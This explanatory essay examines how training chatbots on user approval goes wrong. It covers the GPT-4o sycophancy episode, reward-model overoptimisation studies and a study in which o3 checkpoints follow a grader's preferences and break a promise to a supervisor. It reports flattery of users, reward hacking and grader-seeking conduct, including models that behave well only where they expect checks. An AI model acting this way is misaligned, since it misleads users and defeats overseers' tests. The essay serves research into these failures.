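With a weak penalty, a preference that a quarter of raters don't share decides almost every reply.

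The action W is the choice of reply, the surrogate S is the user's approval, and welfare Y is the good the reply eventually does. For a joke, S and Y are nearly the same. For advice, the surrogacy condition would require that two replies with equal approval do equal good on average. Flattery violates this condition because it raises approval directly, much as clickbait raises clicks. The reward model r̂ adds more error because it only predicts approval.

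### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow its written rules (the Model Spec), and are liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

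Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 3 and a flattering one 2, while the thumbs signal gives them 1 and 3. If the thumbs score is multiplied by a quarter and added to the primary score, the frank reply wins by 3.25 to 2.75. If it is multiplied by three-quarters instead, the flattering reply wins by 4.25 to 3.75, although both signals still give the same scores. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it reports no training runs with one change removed, so we don't know how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy.

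Users quickly noticed the problem. VentureBeat (2025) describes ChatGPT uncritically praising virtually any idea, including destructive ones. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations about hunger pangs when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI itself listed validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the faults.

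Before release, standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the users' reactions. Those reactions were a weak check for sycophancy, because the trial used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage to measure approval, which the model had been partly trained on. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, even though, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), its Model Spec has a whole section against it.

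OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

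OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. It also said it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the measurable results looked good. This last promise probably matters most, because the testers' vague unease was the only evidence of the problem. Volunteers who try a model early will still mostly report their short-term impressions.

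### How far a reward model can be pushed

Researchers had known for years that too much training against a reward model backfires, but human ratings were too expensive to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised replies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

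They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. With d = √KL, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficient α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

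If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2. Since KL for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, this peak corresponds to about 147 replies.

| Replies to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Over-optimisation begins after 147 replies, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More ratings also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. They also calculated, under simplifying assumptions,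 that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with fresh ratings before each, would add β · d · ln k to the gold score.

GPT-4o's failure doesn't seem to lie on the falling part of such a curve. The gold model represents the raters, so its score falls when the raters themselves would stop approving, but the users who tried the April update approved of it. Approval can diverge from benefit well before the curve peaks.

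*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so these methods don't avoid overoptimization.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

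√min(ln M, K).

Optimisation brings gains up to a KL of about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, and beyond that it mostly exploits the reward model's errors. In tests with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a curve in √ln M explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gold score. On this formula, more data helps little, because the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by only 40%.

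### Staying close to the original chatbot

*Correlated Proxies* judges reward hacking against ordinary behaviour, which for a chatbot is how it replied before this training. The paper also proves a lower limit on what optimisation does to the true reward. With r the correlation between proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour, and both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

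χ² is another measure of drift, equal to the average factor by which replies have become more likely, minus 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the developer has no guarantee of improvement.

This suggests penalising χ² instead of KL. A reply that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average, so a χ² penalty is much better at discouraging strange replies that happen to score well. The researchers compared the two penalties using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

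| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Using a penalty matters far more than which penalty is used, and the difference between the last two rows is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. The guarantee also depends on r, which a developer can't calculate without measuring the true reward. Even the large model was a doubtful stand-in for the true reward, and the researchers didn't use it for training because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

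### Raters who reward a step in the right direction

Ratings can mislead even when raters judge well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. An assistant that can't tell which is true may keep serving her vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

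Raters create the same ambiguity when they choose between two courses of action, because they prefer the one that leaves things in a more promising state. The standard fitting method assumes they judge only the rewards already earned, so it assigns reward to the promising state itself.

The paper's main example has three states. We can read them as the work of an automated therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, a case the paper discusses separately. On each day:

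- The therapist may be waiting for a patient, which is worth 0. A new patient arrives with a probability of 1%.
- A patient may be practising resisting an urge for a minute, which is unpleasant and worth −1. The therapist can repeat the exercise the next day or move on to the cure.
- A patient may be cured, which is worth 100. The therapist then goes back to waiting.

Curing every patient takes an average of 102 days per cycle (100 waiting, one practising and one for the cure) and earns 99 per cycle, or 0.97 a day. Keeping one patient practising forever earns −1 a day, the worst possible result.

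Now suppose the learned reward is right about waiting and cures but gives practice a score of 5.

| Policy | True reward per day | Learned reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cure each patient | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Keep one patient practising | −1 | 5 |

A therapist that maximises the learned reward never cures anybody, even though a cure scores 100. The same would happen if practice scored anything above 0.99 instead of 5.

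A rater who looks ahead would score practice much higher than that. If the rater counts everything that follows under the best policy, a day of practice is worth about 97 more than a day of waiting. That is close to the value of a cure, which is worth about 99 more, because practice is one step from a cure. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters compare single steps on this basis, and there are enough ratings, the fitted reward equals these forward-looking values apart from a constant. In this example, even a mixture of 97% true reward and only 3% forward-looking value would still make endless practice the best policy.

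The result depends on a valuable state that is hard to revisit and a promising one that is easy to stay in. The theorem covers only the three-state example and assumes that raters foresee the future perfectly. But something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

A chatbot rewarded for each reply separately has few chances to get stuck repeating a useful step instead of moving on to the goal. The risk is greater if developers reward whole conversations. For example, reassurance may help someone face a difficult decision, but rewarding the reassurance itself encourages the chatbot to keep reassuring them and put off the decision.

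### Asking after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes *hindsight simulation* for chatbots that advise people on decisions. The evaluator, who can be a person or another language model, talks to the chatbot and sees a simulation of what happens next before giving a rating. The researchers trained several open models as consultants this way and compared them with models trained on immediate feedback.

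Suppose a customer needs a television that records programmes, and the shop's chatbot doesn't know whether a certain model does. It can say yes or admit that it isn't sure. Customers who don't yet know the truth rate a yes at 5 and an admission of uncertainty at 3, so saying yes earns the higher rating. Customers who find out before rating give 5 for a correct yes and 1 for a false one. If only 40% of such televisions can record, a yes then averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, so admitting uncertainty earns the higher rating, provided that customers still give it a 3.

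A customer who rates the chatbot immediately has to forecast how the purchase will turn out, so the chatbot can get a higher rating by making her too optimistic. Showing her the outcome first prevents this. As with a surrogate index, though, somebody has to predict the later outcome from what is known now. A simulator can easily show whether a television records, but it is much less likely to predict correctly what a message to an estranged sister will do over the next year. If its predictions are too optimistic, the chatbot will learn to give advice that looks good in the simulation.

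### How users rated conversations that could harm them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Anthropic, looked for signs of such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Other Claude models classified the conversations, without anyone reading the text, by the risk that Claude would distort users' beliefs about reality, that users would hand over their moral judgements to it, or that they would let it take decisions that should reflect their own values. On a test set, over 95% of the classifications were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

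Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Users had visibly acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and regretted something they had done on Claude's advice in 0.018%.

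To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk, all three kinds | Higher |
| User had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User had acted, or made a moral judgement, against her own values | Much lower |

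Users gave lower ratings when they realised something had gone wrong. Most of those who had come to believe something false still did, so they had no reason to complain. Approval is therefore least informative about the replies that mislead people most successfully.

The ratings are of whole conversations, by users who chose to rate them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A person in distress might be grateful for any answer. The researchers also did not follow users after the conversations ended, so the study compares approval with signs of harm in the text, not with how users' lives went.

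A second test was more reassuring about training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and picked replies with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. So a reward model can avoid amplifying the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though this one didn't correct it. The researchers note that the prompts don't represent ordinary use.

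### Models that follow the grader

So far the chatbot has learned whatever the ratings rewarded. A more capable model might learn that something is grading it, work out what the grader rewards, and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because the model behaves as intended wherever the grader rewards the right thing.

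The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made the grader's preferences conflict with those of the user or developer. For each side they generated about 4,600 fictional documents, such as news articles, manuals and internal memos, and trained the model further on them. One copy of the model got documents saying that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones. A second copy got documents saying the reverse. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks much more than the second, the model is following the grader's preference.

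Teaching the model only the grader's preferences would not have been enough, since it might reasonably infer that users share them. Stating the preferences in the prompt could also fail, because a model may recognise a test and give the answer it expects the testers to want. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model couldn't copy an example.

The method gave mostly correct answers on three models that the researchers had each trained to please a different target: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The exception was the model trained to please the user, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues think that model's training was the least successful of the three.

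They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader on points of style. The increase was uneven, and on two of the four main tests it was small or uncertain. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

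In the most striking test, one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader wants the task finished and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
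| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A late model tested only under the second condition would look more honest than the early one. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar pattern. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more. On one point of style, the average difference rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

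The late checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a finished product would break a promise. They do show a different problem from an inaccurate proxy. Suppose one chatbot has learned to flatter because raters liked it, and another flatters because it has worked out that raters reward flattery. If the developer adds a penalty for flattery, the first may well stop altogether, while the second may stop only where it expects somebody to check. Both would pass the developer's new sycophancy test, and a more accurate reward would not distinguish them, because the second chatbot would earn full marks on that too.

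This also makes algorithms more like the employees of contract theory. A reward-seeking model resembles a job training centre whose staff know the date on which officials count its placements, whereas the program steering the boat that circled for points did not represent the fact that it was being scored.

### When the chatbot changes what people want

Hindsight helps when a user learns new facts and judges by the same standards as before, but it helps less when the chatbot has changed those standards.

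Suppose a student wants help writing to her friends and can use either of two chatbots. One coaches her, and the other writes every message for her. At first she cares about sounding like herself. After a year with the second chatbot, she no longer does and mainly wants messages that are quick and smooth.

| Chatbot | Value by her standards at the start | Value by her standards after a year with it |
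|---|---|---|
| Coaches her | 7 | 7 |
| Writes for her | 3 | 9 |

The second chatbot is better if Y means the satisfaction she ends up with, but much worse by her original standards. More ratings can't settle which standard to use, because she would give both answers sincerely. This is a harder version of the problem in Yaoundé, where two styles of counselling led to different choices of contraceptive, but better information might at least show which choices to trust.

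Maximising later approval rewards a system for making its users' tastes easier to satisfy, since users with such tastes reliably give high ratings. This can happen without anyone intending it, because optimisation favours conversations that are followed by higher ratings, and a conversation can raise later ratings by changing the person who gives them.

Always judging by a person's original preferences isn't a good answer either. People take lessons, read novels and see therapists partly to change what they care about, and this rule would count those changes as damage. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, and they ask whether someone's judgements and actions are authentic to those values. That seems closer to what matters, but the values rarely appear in a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm. It might be easier to judge how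 a change came about, for example whether the student knew that the chatbot could affect how she writes and whether she could still choose to write for herself. Answering those questions requires evidence other than the ratings.

### The case for keeping human ratings

Despite these problems, ratings have value. OpenAI still calls the thumbs signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users also know things that developers don't, such as whether an explanation made sense to them or a reply answered the question they meant to ask. In *Correlated Proxies*, training with a penalty improved on the original chatbot, and Gao and colleagues' curves show a real gain early in optimisation.

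The alternatives also depend on human judgement. Developers increasingly train models on written principles, but people have to write those principles and decide whether a reply follows them. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in April 2025, when first testers and then the public noticed that its model was breaking the rule. A company that ignored user feedback would have taken longer to find out.

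Limiting what the ratings control makes more sense. A developer can give ratings a modest weight among other signals, and can stop optimising sooner if it has few ratings. Inverse reward design suggests similar caution about replies unlike any that people rated. In conversations about personal decisions, complaints are more trustworthy than praise, because the Claude study found that ratings dropped sharply once users felt regret but not while they remained misled.

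A developer could also ask a random sample of users, some weeks after they sought advice, what they did and how it turned out. This would be slow, many people wouldn't answer, and it wouldn't resolve cases where the chatbot had changed what they wanted. But it would measure something closer to Y than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does. The developer would have to keep at least some of the answers out of training so that they could serve as an independent check on the model.
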